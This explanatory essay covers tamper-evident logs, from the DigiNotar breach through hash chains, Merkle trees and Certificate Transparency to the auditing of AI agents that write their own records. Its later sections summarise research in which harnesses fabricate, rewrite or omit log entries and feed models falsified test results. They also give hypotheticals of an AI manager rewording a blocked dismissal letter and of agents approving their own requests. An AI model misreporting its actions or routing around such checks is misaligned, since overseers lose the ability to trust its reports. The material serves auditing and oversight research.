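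Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), a security company's report for the Dutch interior ministry, dates the break-in to 17 June. The intruder reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and produced the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it found and by the end of the month thought it had repaired the damage. But it had missed a certificate for Google that someone used in August to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

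### Why a clean log proved nothing

The intruder had taken over all eight certificate servers, and each server stored its own log. Fox-IT concluded that a lack of suspicious entries did not prove that nothing had happened.

If a log records every certificate and nobody can alter it, a missing entry shows that a certificate was never issued. But if an intruder can delete entries, the log may look clean even after they have issued a certificate. Fox-IT described how an intruder could back up the database and logs, issue some certificates and then restore the backup, removing all the evidence.

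The log of DigiNotar's server for taxi drivers' certificates contained nothing unusual, but investigators found 24 serial numbers on that server that matched no known certificate. The log of the server for shop payments was also clean, but Fox-IT had a different reason for exempting the payment certificates from its advice to revoke everything. The server could sign certificates only while a particular smartcard was activating its key, and DigiNotar said the card had been in a vault throughout the break-in. A paper record of when staff took out each card might have cleared other servers too.

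The log software also had a signature check, which a DigiNotar employee ran on the files. Only two failed, both from the same server. One of them had ended abruptly when staff found the server issuing false certificates and shut it down. The signatures protected only entries that existed, so the files on either side of two long gaps passed. One of these was an eight-hour gap on the server for government certificates, where the intruder had presumably switched off the logging.

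The suspicious entries that remained were more useful. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates from them but treated the list as incomplete. An intruder has an obvious reason to delete such entries but much less reason to invent them. Similarly, an employer's log is more convincing when it records a conveyor fault that helps the worker than when it records no fault.

DigiNotar discovered the break-in through a routine test that compared the certificates on its servers with the back office's administrative records. The test had been out of order, and when it resumed on 19 July, it found certificates with no back-office record. The missed Google certificate came to light on 28 August because Google's Chrome browser made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. Chrome blocked the certificate, and a Gmail user reported the warning on a public forum.

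### Moving the log out of reach

The simplest protection is to let software add entries to a log but not change or delete them. This stops ordinary users from altering the log, but DigiNotar's intruder had full administrative rights and could have changed the permissions.

Fox-IT recommended keeping important logs on a separate machine, if necessary behind a gateway that lets data through in only one direction. The intruder could then have blocked new entries or sent false ones, but could not have changed or deleted entries already sent. If each server also sent a routine entry every minute, the log machine could raise an alarm when the entries stopped.

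Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, agree that a constant, reliable link to a trusted machine largely solves the problem. The difficulty for a worker is deciding whom to trust. An employer can protect the log from a manager acting alone by giving the disciplinary software and the log machine different administrators, but both work for the employer.

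Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography alone can't prevent someone from deleting log entries, only help others detect the deletion. Write-once storage, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout, makes entries physically difficult to change, and US securities regulators wrote it into their rules. However, someone with access to the discs could replace one with a new disc containing a different history, so a reader needs some way to tell which is the original.

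### A chain of eight disciplinary entries

A hash chain makes each entry's hash depend on every earlier entry. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted to make it infeasible to backdate a document, even with the help of the service that dated it. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) credits their work with introducing the idea of chaining hashes in this way. The rule for entry number i is:

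hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, the two bars mean joining them end to end, and H is the hash function. Everyone agrees on a starting value, h₀.

Suppose the packer's disciplinary log contains eight weekly scores. Any score below 95 counts as a warning, and five warnings lead to dismissal. She has four. A real log would use a hash function such as SHA-256, but this example uses one simple enough to calculate by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new score and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 0 and the first score is 92, so the first hash is 092. The second score is 96, so the second hash is 7 × 92 + 96, or 740.

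Someone then changes the third score from 97 to 92, giving her a fifth warning.

| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Hash after the third score becomes 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 092 | 092 |
| 2 | 96 | 740 | 740 |
| 3 | 97 | 277 | 272 |
| 4 | 93 | 032 | 997 |
| 5 | 98 | 322 | 077 |
| 6 | 94 | 348 | 633 |
| 7 | 96 | 532 | 527 |
| 8 | 91 | 815 | 780 |

If the person changes only the score, the stored hash of 277 no longer matches it. Replacing 277 with 272 makes the fourth hash wrong, and correcting each hash makes the next one wrong, to the end of the log. The first two hashes stay the same, but the other six have to change.

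The toy hash has a serious weakness. If the person also raises the fourth score from 93 to 128, the fourth hash returns to 032 and all the later hashes match again. The check value in American truck logs is weak for a similar reason. Cryptographers design functions such as SHA-256 so that nobody can feasibly find a second change that cancels out the first.

Even SHA-256 would not stop an employer from recalculating the whole chain. The formula is public, and a computer can replace six hashes in a fraction of a second. An investigator who receives only the new log, which ends in 780, will find that every hash matches its entry, just as in the original.

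### Replacing and erasing the keys

A secret key can stop an intruder from recalculating entries written before the break-in. In 1997, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this property forward integrity. Schneier and Kelsey combined it with a hash chain. In their design, the machine that keeps the log shares a starting key with a trusted machine. For each entry, it uses the current key to calculate an authentication code, which nobody can produce without that key. It then hashes the key to make the next one and erases the old one:

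codeᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ)

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

MAC stands for message authentication code, and kᵢ is the key for entry i. Anyone with the third key can calculate the fourth, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fourth to the third. The trusted machine keeps the starting key, so it can calculate all the later ones and check every code.

Suppose an intruder takes over the log machine after the fifth entry. The machine now holds only the sixth key, so the intruder can't produce a valid code for an altered third entry, but they can write whatever they like from the sixth entry onwards. They can also delete the entire log, though the trusted machine will detect the deletion when it next requests the log. If they get in just before the machine erases the fifth key, they can rewrite the fifth entry too.

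This would have protected DigiNotar's records from before July, but not those from the weeks when the intruder controlled the servers. The older records still mattered because Fox-IT could not rule out that the intruder had copied genuine certificates, keeping their serial numbers and dates but substituting a different public key, so nobody could rely on the genuine certificates either. Protected fingerprints of the originals could have exposed such copies. DigiNotar's logs did contain a fingerprint of each certificate, but these were far less useful because Fox-IT could not establish what data the software had used to calculate them.

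Erasing keys gives a worker less protection from her employer, because the employer runs the log machine from the start. The employer could copy the first key before making any entries and later use the copy to recalculate both the hashes and the codes. Even an honest employer cannot easily prove that it kept no copy.

### A checkpoint in someone else's hands

The packer's union can detect the change to her third score by keeping one number, the checkpoint it received after the eighth entry. If that checkpoint was 815, a log that now ends in 780 can't be the same log. The employer can recalculate its own chain, but it can't change the union's copy of the checkpoint.

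A checkpoint from the second week would not reveal a change to the third entry, because it would be 740 in both versions. The employer can therefore alter an entry without detection until it lodges the next checkpoint. Weekly checkpoints keep this period short and help to locate a change. Here, the union would find that 740 still matched but 277 did not, so the change must be in the third entry. The union would need a copy of the original entry to learn that the score was 97.

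A checkpoint can also be published in a newspaper. Decentralized Thoughts reports that the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, and shows 2018 photographs of Haber with the then-current hash circled in the New York Times. Anyone who wanted to change the records behind that hash undetected would have to replace the printed copies in homes and libraries. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines could also record each other's hashes in their own logs. Two warehouses could do this, although workers would benefit more if different companies owned them.

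*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system for AI agents that puts checkpoints on a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. Lodging a checkpoint after every 100 events cost $2.30 for 100,000 events. In tests, the full system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and every attempt to show conflicting histories, with no false alarms, as the mathematics would predict. The tests did not cover entries that were already false when the system recorded them. The designers also do not claim that every event reaches the recorder, and missing events are a particular problem when AI agents write their own records.

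An employer and a union would rarely need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is most useful when the two sides have not agreed in advance on who will hold the checkpoints. If they have agreed, the employer could instead send the union the latest checkpoint in a dated email every Friday, as long as the union keeps the emails.

### Merkle trees and shorter proofs

Checking one entry in a long hash chain takes a lot of data. To prove that the packer's third score belongs to the log ending in 815, the employer would have to supply the second hash, the third score and all five later scores. In a log covering the whole warehouse, many of those later entries would be about other people.

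A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the employer hashes each entry, then combines the eight hashes into four, the four into two and the two into one. The final hash, called the root, is the checkpoint. The table shows which hashes change if the third entry changes and which ones the employer must supply to prove that the entry is in the log.

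| Level | Entries each hash covers | Hash that changes with entry 3 | Hash needed to prove entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entries | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Pairs | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 3–4 | 1–2 |
| Groups of four | 1–4, 5–8 | 1–4 | 5–8 |
| Root | 1–8 | 1–8 | None |

The packer hashes her copy of the third entry and combines the result with the hash of entry 4. She combines that with the hash for entries 1–2, then with the hash for entries 5–8. If the result equals the root in the union's files, her entry was in the log when the union received that root. This is an inclusion proof. It needs three hashes and reveals none of the other seven entries.

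Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that proving a randomly chosen entry was in a log of 80 million entries could take 800 megabytes with a conventional hash chain and 3 kilobytes with the paper's tree.

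An inclusion proof links one entry to one root, but it does not prove that this week's log still contains everything from last week's. Crosby and Wallach therefore designed a tree that could also produce a proof of this, now usually called a consistency proof. Suppose the union has the root from when the log had six entries, and the employer now sends the root for eight, along with the hashes for entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The union combines the hash for 1–4 with the hash for 5–6, which should give the old root. It then combines 5–6 with 7–8, and combines 1–4 with the result, which should give the new root. If both match, the union knows that the first six entries have not changed, without having read any of them.

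Logs that reveal changes were already fast enough in 2009, when Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core. If 1,000 warehouse workers each scanned 100 items an hour, they would produce about 28 scans per second. It is harder to ensure that someone asks for the proofs and checks them. An employer that knows nobody will check an entry or a checkpoint can change the log without being caught.

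### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed after the DigiNotar breach, lets anyone do this checking. It uses Merkle trees in the way Crosby and Wallach described (Nordberg, *Auditable logs?*, 2014).

Before a website starts using a new certificate, the certificate authority normally submits it to several public logs. Each log returns a signed, dated promise to include the certificate within a fixed period, typically a day. The website sends these promises to visitors' browsers along with the certificate. Major browsers, including Chrome and Safari, reject publicly trusted certificates that come with too few promises.

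Monitors are programs that read every entry in the logs, check the logs' consistency and look for particular website names. Google can run a monitor that reports every new certificate for its sites, and its staff can compare the report with the certificates Google ordered. The log can't identify a false certificate from DigiNotar on its own, because the certificate would carry a genuine DigiNotar signature.

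If browsers had enforced this rule in 2011, they would have rejected the intruder's Google certificate unless it was in the logs. If the intruder had submitted it, Google could have discovered it within about a day, even if the intruder had deleted every trace from DigiNotar's servers. Certificate Transparency would not have prevented the intruder from issuing the certificate, and a small organisation might still have missed a fraudulent one if nobody was checking the logs on its behalf. But the rule makes it hard to use a certificate without leaving a public record, which is a much stronger protection than asking certificate authorities to keep good logs.

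### Different histories for different readers

A dishonest log operator can also keep two versions of a log. Suppose the employer shows the packer a version in which her third score is 97, shows a tribunal one in which it is 92, and signs a separate root for each. The packer and the tribunal can each get valid inclusion proofs, and valid consistency proofs as their versions grow, so neither will find anything wrong by checking only their own version.

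They can discover the deception by comparing roots. If both roots cover eight entries but differ, the employer's two signatures prove that it signed conflicting histories. If one root covers eight entries and the other ten, they can ask the employer for a consistency proof, which it won't be able to provide. Crosby and Wallach suggest that people who use the log pass its roots to several auditors, who compare them. The employer could also publish one root where everyone can see it, as Surety does in the newspaper.

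Witnesses make this comparison part of the system. A witness stores the last root it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one. The packer and the tribunal accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. A witness doesn't need to read the entries, so a regulator or even a rival company could act as one without seeing anyone's disciplinary record.

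The number of signatures a root needs affects how many dishonest witnesses the system can tolerate. Suppose there are three witnesses and a root needs two signatures. Two conflicting roots would need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. An honest witness would refuse, but a dishonest one could sign both, and the employer could then get the second signature for each root from a different honest witness. If a root needs three signatures from four witnesses, at least two witnesses would have to sign both roots, so one dishonest witness would not be enough.

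Witnesses check only that the history stays the same, so they could all sign a log whose scores were wrong from the start.

### Adapting these logs for personnel records

Certificates are meant for the public, so anyone can read a Certificate Transparency log. A public log of warnings and sickness absences would do more harm than the unfair decisions it was meant to expose. An employer could keep the entries private and publish only the roots, or send the roots to a union and a regulator. Similarly, Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event, store them separately and put only the root on the blockchain.

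Publishing a hash of each entry would be much riskier than publishing the root. Suppose each entry contains a worker's name, the date and a score between 0 and 100 with one decimal place. For 1,000 workers, there are only about a million possible entries each week. Anyone with a list of names could hash them all within seconds on an ordinary computer and learn everyone's score. The employer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and keeping that number secret from outsiders. The packer would need the random number for each of her own entries to check its hash.

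Inclusion proofs need the same precaution. The proof for the packer's third entry contains the hash of the fourth, which might belong to a colleague. Without the random number, the packer could try every likely score until one matched that hash.

Some people need to read more than one worker's entries. A union representative investigating favouritism would want to know which warnings managers had cancelled for other workers. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, each entry has its own encryption key, which depends partly on the entry's type, so the trusted machine can give the representative the keys to attendance warnings but not to medical notes. Bindschaedler and colleagues also use a separate key for each event, so an auditor investigating three events out of 1,000 can receive three keys. But they warn that a court order for the key to a whole batch would expose every event in it.

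No outsider could then read the whole log as a monitor does. Each worker would have to check her own entries, and she couldn't ask for proof of a warning she didn't know about. An employer and a union could solve much of this with a rule like the one browsers apply to certificates. A warning would count towards dismissal only if the worker had received a copy of it and an inclusion proof within, say, a week. The employer would then gain nothing by adding a secret warning, or by backdating one after the worker complained.

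A log that never deletes anything also conflicts with data protection law. Under the GDPR, an employer may not keep personal data for longer than it needs them, and people can often have their data erased, with exceptions such as data needed for a legal claim. France's highest administrative court found that Amazon kept too much detailed data for 31 days, so an employer could hardly justify keeping every scan forever on the grounds that its hash chain requires it.

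In the simple chain above, nobody can recalculate the third hash once the employer deletes the third score. With a Merkle tree, the employer can delete the entry and its random number but keep their hash, and the inclusion proofs for all other entries still work. The employer can't erase a single entry from a write-once disc, but if it encrypted that entry with a separate key, it can destroy every copy of the key. It must also delete any readable copies of the entry in its backups.

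The leftover hash may be personal data. While the employer has the entry and the random number, it can connect the hash to the packer and should treat it as information about her. Once the employer has destroyed both, there is a good argument that the hash no longer identifies anyone. That argument is weaker if a separate index still links the hash to her, so the employer would have to delete the index too.

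The right to erase entries could also give a dishonest employer an excuse to remove evidence. It might delete the cancelled warning that helps the packer and say that its retention period had expired. Crosby and Wallach's tree can include information about the entries in each branch, such as the date until which the employer must keep them. If the employer deleted an entry early, it could not prove that the deletion followed the agreed rule. Even after a legitimate deletion, the packer could still show that her third score was 97 when the union received the root, if she had kept the entry, its random number and the inclusion proof.

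## AI agents that write their own records

A union can't use its checkpoints to detect a score that was already wrong when the software recorded it, or a warning the software never recorded. This is a bigger problem when an AI agent manages people, because the program that carries out the agent's actions usually also writes the only log of them.

### Why the harness is the only writer

An AI agent such as Luna needs a harness, a program that turns the language model's output into actions. The harness sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far, then reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a request to search the attendance records or send an email, the harness carries it out and gives the model the result.

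Everything passes through the harness, which has to keep the conversation to continue it, so its developers can get a log with almost no extra work by saving the conversation to a file. This log is enough for resuming an interrupted task or finding a bug, but it can leave out steps that matter in a dispute. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auditable Agents* that existing tools rarely record retries, approvals and handoffs between agents as distinct steps.

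Suppose an agent drafts a letter dismissing a packer for taking sick leave. A policy check blocks the letter, the agent rewrites it to cite her scores instead, and a manager approves the new version. If the log contains only the approved letter, the dismissal looks like a routine response to low scores.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, investigated whether an outsider can check the records that AI agents write themselves. They published their first results in September 2026 and added more runs in November. They first searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for writing software, for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. None had one. Thirteen kept nothing suitable. The other three kept a log that the harness could add to but not rewrite, and one of these included a checksum that the harness calculated itself.

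A language model read the source code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company repeated the review, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that qualified. People checked some other parts of the audit but not this one. The audit also left out products whose source code is not public, which would exclude most commercial personnel software. An employer buying such software should ask the supplier whether anything besides the harness, the software that runs the agent, records what the agent does.

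### False logs that pass their own checks

The easiest protection to add to a harness is a hash chain, which reveals later changes to a log. Dai and colleagues added one to aider, a coding agent, and then made aider write false logs as it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the logs after aider wrote them.

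Some logs were also incomplete without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one in a reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same with some calls that contain an invalid argument. In 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the logs were missing tool calls for one of these reasons, and nothing in them indicated a gap.

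An AI manager's log could mislead an investigator. Suppose one reply from the model contains requests to cut a worker's hours, send her a warning and advertise her job. The harness rejects that reply, and the model's next reply contains only the request to send the warning. If the log omits the rejected reply, an investigator could conclude that the agent had started with the mildest step.

Dai and colleagues found that 33 of the 365 unaltered logs from the five harnesses they tested would mislead a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. A reader who had only the log could not tell whether it was misleading.

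### What model and human readers noticed

To measure what a careful reader could detect, the researchers gave the five harnesses fourteen programming tasks, with up to seven minutes for each. Eight tasks recreated faults from real business systems with invented data, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs. The researchers repeated these runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and did another 84 with GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

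Three models then read the logs from the Claude runs, along with the original failed test and the final changes to the code. They correctly named the software fault in 74 to 91 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent or less when they had only the finished code. But when they had to label what they quoted as evidence as either the agent's own words or something that corroborated them, all three overstated the corroborated share, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

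Next, the researchers altered each of 115 logs by removing, rewriting or inventing one item. They refined their method until a model that saw both versions side by side picked the altered one only 57.5 per cent of the time, close to chance. The readers saw one version at a time. On the human panel, three people judged each version and the majority decided.

| Reader | Altered logs it flagged | Clean logs it flagged |
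|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean logs, so an employer that acted on its flags would often be wrong. The human panel missed nearly two-thirds of the alterations. Its members were volunteers the researchers knew at their own institution. Professional auditors might do better, but they too would have only the harness's logs to read.

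Claude's answers also depended on how the question was worded. It flagged all 14 of aider's false logs that contained an invented sentence when the researchers asked whether the logs were faithful accounts. When they asked only what had happened, it repeated the invented sentence every time, attributing it to the agent. A personnel officer who only asks an AI assistant to summarise an agent's log is therefore less likely to learn that part of it was invented.

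Omissions were harder to notice, even with a direct question. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 honest logs, so its flags did not help identify the incomplete logs.

### A second writer at both boundaries

A harness can write anything in its log, but it can't do its job without sending requests to the model and acting on its environment. Dai and colleagues used separate programs to record both kinds of activity. One passes requests and replies between the harness and the model and keeps a copy of each. The other records every process that starts and every file that changes in the environment. Together these records form a ledger that the harness can't alter.

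A program then compares the ledger with the harness's log. Items found only in the ledger were omitted from the log, while items found only in the log were either invented or rewritten by the harness. The table applies this comparison to an imaginary AI manager.

| What happened | Harness's log | Ledger | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model asked to cut the packer's hours | Nothing | The request | Omission |
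| Nobody discussed the warning with her | "Worker accepted the warning" | Nothing | Fabrication |
| The model recommended a verbal warning | A written warning | A verbal warning | Rewrite |
| The model asked to email her the new rota | The request | The request | Match |

The environment boundary matters because a harness could also pass false information to the model. Suppose the time clock records an arrival at 8:55, but the harness passes it to the model as 9:20. The model then records a late arrival, and both the log and the copy of the model's messages contain the false time. Only a record from the time clock could reveal the error.

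Dai and colleagues tested a coding version of this problem. In 14 runs, they changed the result of any failed software test to a pass before it reached the model or the log, so the copy of the model's messages contained the false result. The environment had separately recorded the test program's exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs in which a test had failed and raised no false alarms in 14 control runs.

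### How many alterations the comparison found

The test on the 84 GPT-5.5 runs was the fairest because the researchers had fixed the comparison rules before those logs existed. They altered copies of 66 logs, and the comparison detected 64 of the alterations: all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It flagged no fabrications or rewrites in the 84 unaltered logs. It reported omissions in 15 of them, all tool calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped.

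Rules that never flag a clean log may be too lenient. To check for this, the researchers compared clean logs from this test and an earlier one with ledgers from different runs, and the rules flagged all 199.

The earlier test used altered logs from the DeepSeek runs, in the formats of all five harnesses. The comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but its false-alarm rate is less certain. A harness legitimately adds some text of its own, so the rules need exemptions, and the researchers wrote some of these after reading the logs. The comparison wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs with only the exemptions named beforehand, and one with all of them. The lower count makes the method look more accurate than it is, because exemptions written after reading the logs can be fitted to the false alarms in them. Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because the harness never sends the last tool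 result of a run back to the model, so the model-side record had no match for it.

The result on the 84 clean logs is therefore more convincing, although it came from only three harnesses. The researchers later tested the other two harnesses under the same fixed rules and found 52 of 56 alterations, again without wrongly reporting a fabrication or rewrite in any clean log. In adversarial tests, they also found a weakness in the comparison and fixed it.

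### When the employer runs the ledger

All of these runs were programming tasks that took seven minutes or less. An agent like Luna works for months, and its important actions are emails, phone calls and rota changes. Nobody has shown that the same rules would work on logs of those actions. The email service, the phone company and the rota software would have to supply the environment side of the ledger, and someone would have to match records that were not designed to be matched.

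A more serious limit for workers is that Dai and colleagues assume whoever runs the ledger is honest. In an employment dispute, that would probably be the employer, who could edit the ledger to match the harness's log. The comparison would then show no discrepancy.

A copy that the operator does not hold can reveal such an edit, and the model's supplier may keep its own record of every request and reply. The researchers retrieved the supplier's copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and each matched the ledger exactly. A worker would probably need the employer's cooperation or a court order to get these copies, because the employer is the supplier's customer. The copies also show only what was sent to the model and what it returned, so the worker's own inbox is better evidence that an email arrived.

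### Why integrity can't establish completeness

In the aider experiment, false logs passed an integrity check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves more generally that no integrity check on an agent's own log can establish that the log is complete.

Suppose the harness's log for March contains three dismissals, each with a manager's approval. If there was also a fourth dismissal that no manager approved, and the harness left it out, the log would be the same down to the last hash. Any method that judges from this log alone must therefore give the same answer whether there were three dismissals or four, so it cannot establish whether managers approved every dismissal.

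If the harness records three dismissals and skips a fourth, signatures and outside checkpoints don't reveal the omission, because they cover only the three entries it submits. Numbering the entries doesn't reveal it either, because the harness never assigns the fourth dismissal a number, so the sequence has no gap.

The proof assumes that the harness may omit events but never invents them, which is a favorable assumption about the harness. It also assumes that no independent record would reveal the missing dismissal. If an outside payroll company stopped paying four people in March, an auditor could use its records to tell the two versions apart.

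A log can lose entries without anyone deleting them. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested what happened when several programs wrote to the same log at once. With two writers, 9.66 per cent of the entries silently disappeared, and with eight, 31.32 per cent did. An employer whose agents share a log could lose the record of a cancelled warning this way and truthfully deny deleting it.

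### Checking whether a manager approved every dismissal

If an employer claims that "a manager approved every dismissal", nobody can check the claim without knowing what period it covers and what counts as approval. A single click that approves 40 dismissals might count as approval under the employer's definition.

Under Zhao and colleagues' method, whoever makes a claim must specify four things before anyone examines the evidence. The table lists these for the packer's warehouse, with invented details.

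| Element | For the packer's warehouse |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Dismissal policy, version 2: a signed-in manager must approve the exact letter before the dismissal takes effect |
| Actions and period | Every dismissal at the warehouse in one calendar month |
| Records and their writers | The agent's log, by the harness; the approval log, by a separate supplier's system, with the manager's name, the time and a hash of the letter; the list of people whose pay stopped, by an outside payroll company; the letters, from the workers who received them |
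| Decision rule | Supported if the records capture every dismissal and each has a matching earlier approval. Contradicted if a dismissal took place and a complete approval log has no such approval. Otherwise undecidable |

Under this decision rule, one dismissal without an approval is enough to contradict the claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor has to account for everyone. The payroll list helps, but the employer could describe a dismissal as a resignation, so the auditor should also contact the people who supposedly resigned.

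Suppose the employer makes the same claim for three months, and four people lost their jobs in each.

| Month | What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | All other leavers confirm that they resigned. The approval log is complete, and an earlier approval matches each of the four letters | Supported |
| April | The approval log is complete but has only three matching approvals. For the packer, the agent's log contains a chat message in which her manager typed "fine" | Contradicted |
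| May | Three approvals match. The supplier lost a day of the approval log while moving its system, and the fourth approval may have been on that day | Undecidable |

In April, the chat message is not enough to support the claim, because the policy requires approval of the exact letter in the separate system. The manager may have meant to approve the dismissal, or may have been answering another question. In May, the agent's log might contain an entry stating that a manager approved the fourth dismissal, but the harness wrote that entry itself, so the auditor can't use it to confirm the approval. The auditor also can't call the dismissal a breach, since the approval may have existed. The auditor should report that the claim is undecidable and that the supplier lost the record needed to settle it.

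The supported result for March means only that managers approved four particular letters beforehand. A manager who never opened the maintenance tickets would pass this check. An employer that wants credit for real reviews needs a stronger claim, perhaps that the reviewer opened the tickets for the worker's bench before approving the letter. The maintenance system's access log could then serve as the independent record.

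The employer has to decide what to record before a dispute arises. Nian and colleagues point out that one missing field can make a class of rules impossible to check. If the approval log has no field for the letter's hash, its entries cannot show which letter a manager approved. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems but, as Zhao and colleagues note, does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

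A dismissal also depends on decisions people made long before it. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that an audit trail should link technical events, such as a change of model, to the approvals and exemptions behind them. Such a trail would show which model Luna was using when it recommended a dismissal, a point on which press reports conflict.

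Zhao and colleagues developed their proposed method using a constructed case about an agent that emails documents. They have not tested whether auditors who use it reach the right verdicts.

### Separating proposals from approvals

The manager's "fine" in April was weak evidence partly because the same harness had proposed the dismissal and recorded the reply. Accountants have long avoided this problem by separating duties so that nobody both proposes and approves a sensitive transaction. NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, includes separation of duties and calls for protecting audit records from unauthorised changes and deletion.

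Jing applies the principle to AI agents by having separate components plan an action, approve it, carry it out and audit it. For a dismissal, the agent could draft the letter, a manager could approve it in a system that the agent can't write to, and the personnel system could refuse to send any letter without a matching approval. This would have stopped April's dismissal instead of only revealing the breach afterwards.

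Using several agents doesn't guarantee that requests and approvals stay separate. Jing quotes a warning from an industry analysis that agents can route requests through one another and so, in effect, approve their own. People can undermine the separation too. At Andon Market, staff prompted Luna to reconsider the dismissal and then approved its recommendation, so their approval would not be an independent check even if it were perfectly recorded.

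### Grading an auditor's independence

Someone has to compare all these records, and an employer may give the job to another AI agent. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade three things from 0 to 3: who controls the auditor, which components it shares with the system it audits, and how hard the evidence would be to falsify. They argue that simply calling an auditor independent or not isn't enough.

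| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Shared components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model version, instructions and tools | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team under the same management | Different model version, but some shared tools or hosting | Logs that the operator or supplier could alter |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | Different model family, supplier and tools | Signed records with checkpoints that an outsider holds |
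| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No shared AI components, or fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Signed records from hardware that can prove which program ran |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator might appoint an auditor (3) who uses the employer's own AI model (0) to read the agent's account of itself (0). This audit gets a 0, although the average is 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that someone who wants an undeserved good result needs to exploit only one weakness. The regulator's authority does not help if the auditor's model makes the same mistake as the employer's.

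Shared mistakes also limit the value of asking more models. If the errors of n reviewers have a correlation of ρ, the reviewers are worth this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44. At that level, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less information than three independent ones. If every model treats a gap in the packer's scans as idleness, agreement among nine models is not much better evidence than one model's judgment, and a person who checks the maintenance tickets could learn more than all nine.

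Using a mathematical model whose inputs they chose themselves, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal audit team using a second agent from the same model family would find and report only 5.9 per cent of the faults that the first agent missed. They did not measure this rate, and it covers only the types of fault that such an audit could see.

Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that each agent misses 10 per cent of faults, that 90 per cent of those misses have a cause common to both agents, and that the internal team discloses 60 per cent of what the second agent finds. Out of 1,000 faults, the first agent misses 100, and the second misses about 90 of the same ones and catches the other ten. The internal team reports six of those ten, which is 6 per cent of the first agent's misses. With other inputs that Ghanem and Al-Bander consider plausible, this share ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent.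 The model also excludes anything the human auditors discover themselves, so the figure should not be used as an estimate for any real employer.

The weakest-link rule also discards useful information. An internal team with a completely different model and the strongest evidence gets a 1 because of its management, while an outside firm with middling marks throughout gets a 2. Yet in the paper's calculations, which again use assumed inputs, the internal team does better in the worst case, at 51.6 per cent against 45.8. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this limitation and want auditors to publish all three grades.

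A record with a high evidence grade can still be incomplete. Suppose an employer exports the packer's scans with a tool that stops at 10,000 rows. The employer can sign the file and lodge the hash with her union, but the afternoon's scans will still be missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the collection finished, what it was supposed to cover and what it left out.

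Existing rules on auditors rarely cover the independence of the AI models and logs that auditors use. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but according to Ghanem and Al-Bander, its definition of independence concerns only who the auditor is. An auditor could meet that definition while using the same AI model as the hiring tool and relying on logs that the employer could edit.

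### Storage, privacy and new parties to trust

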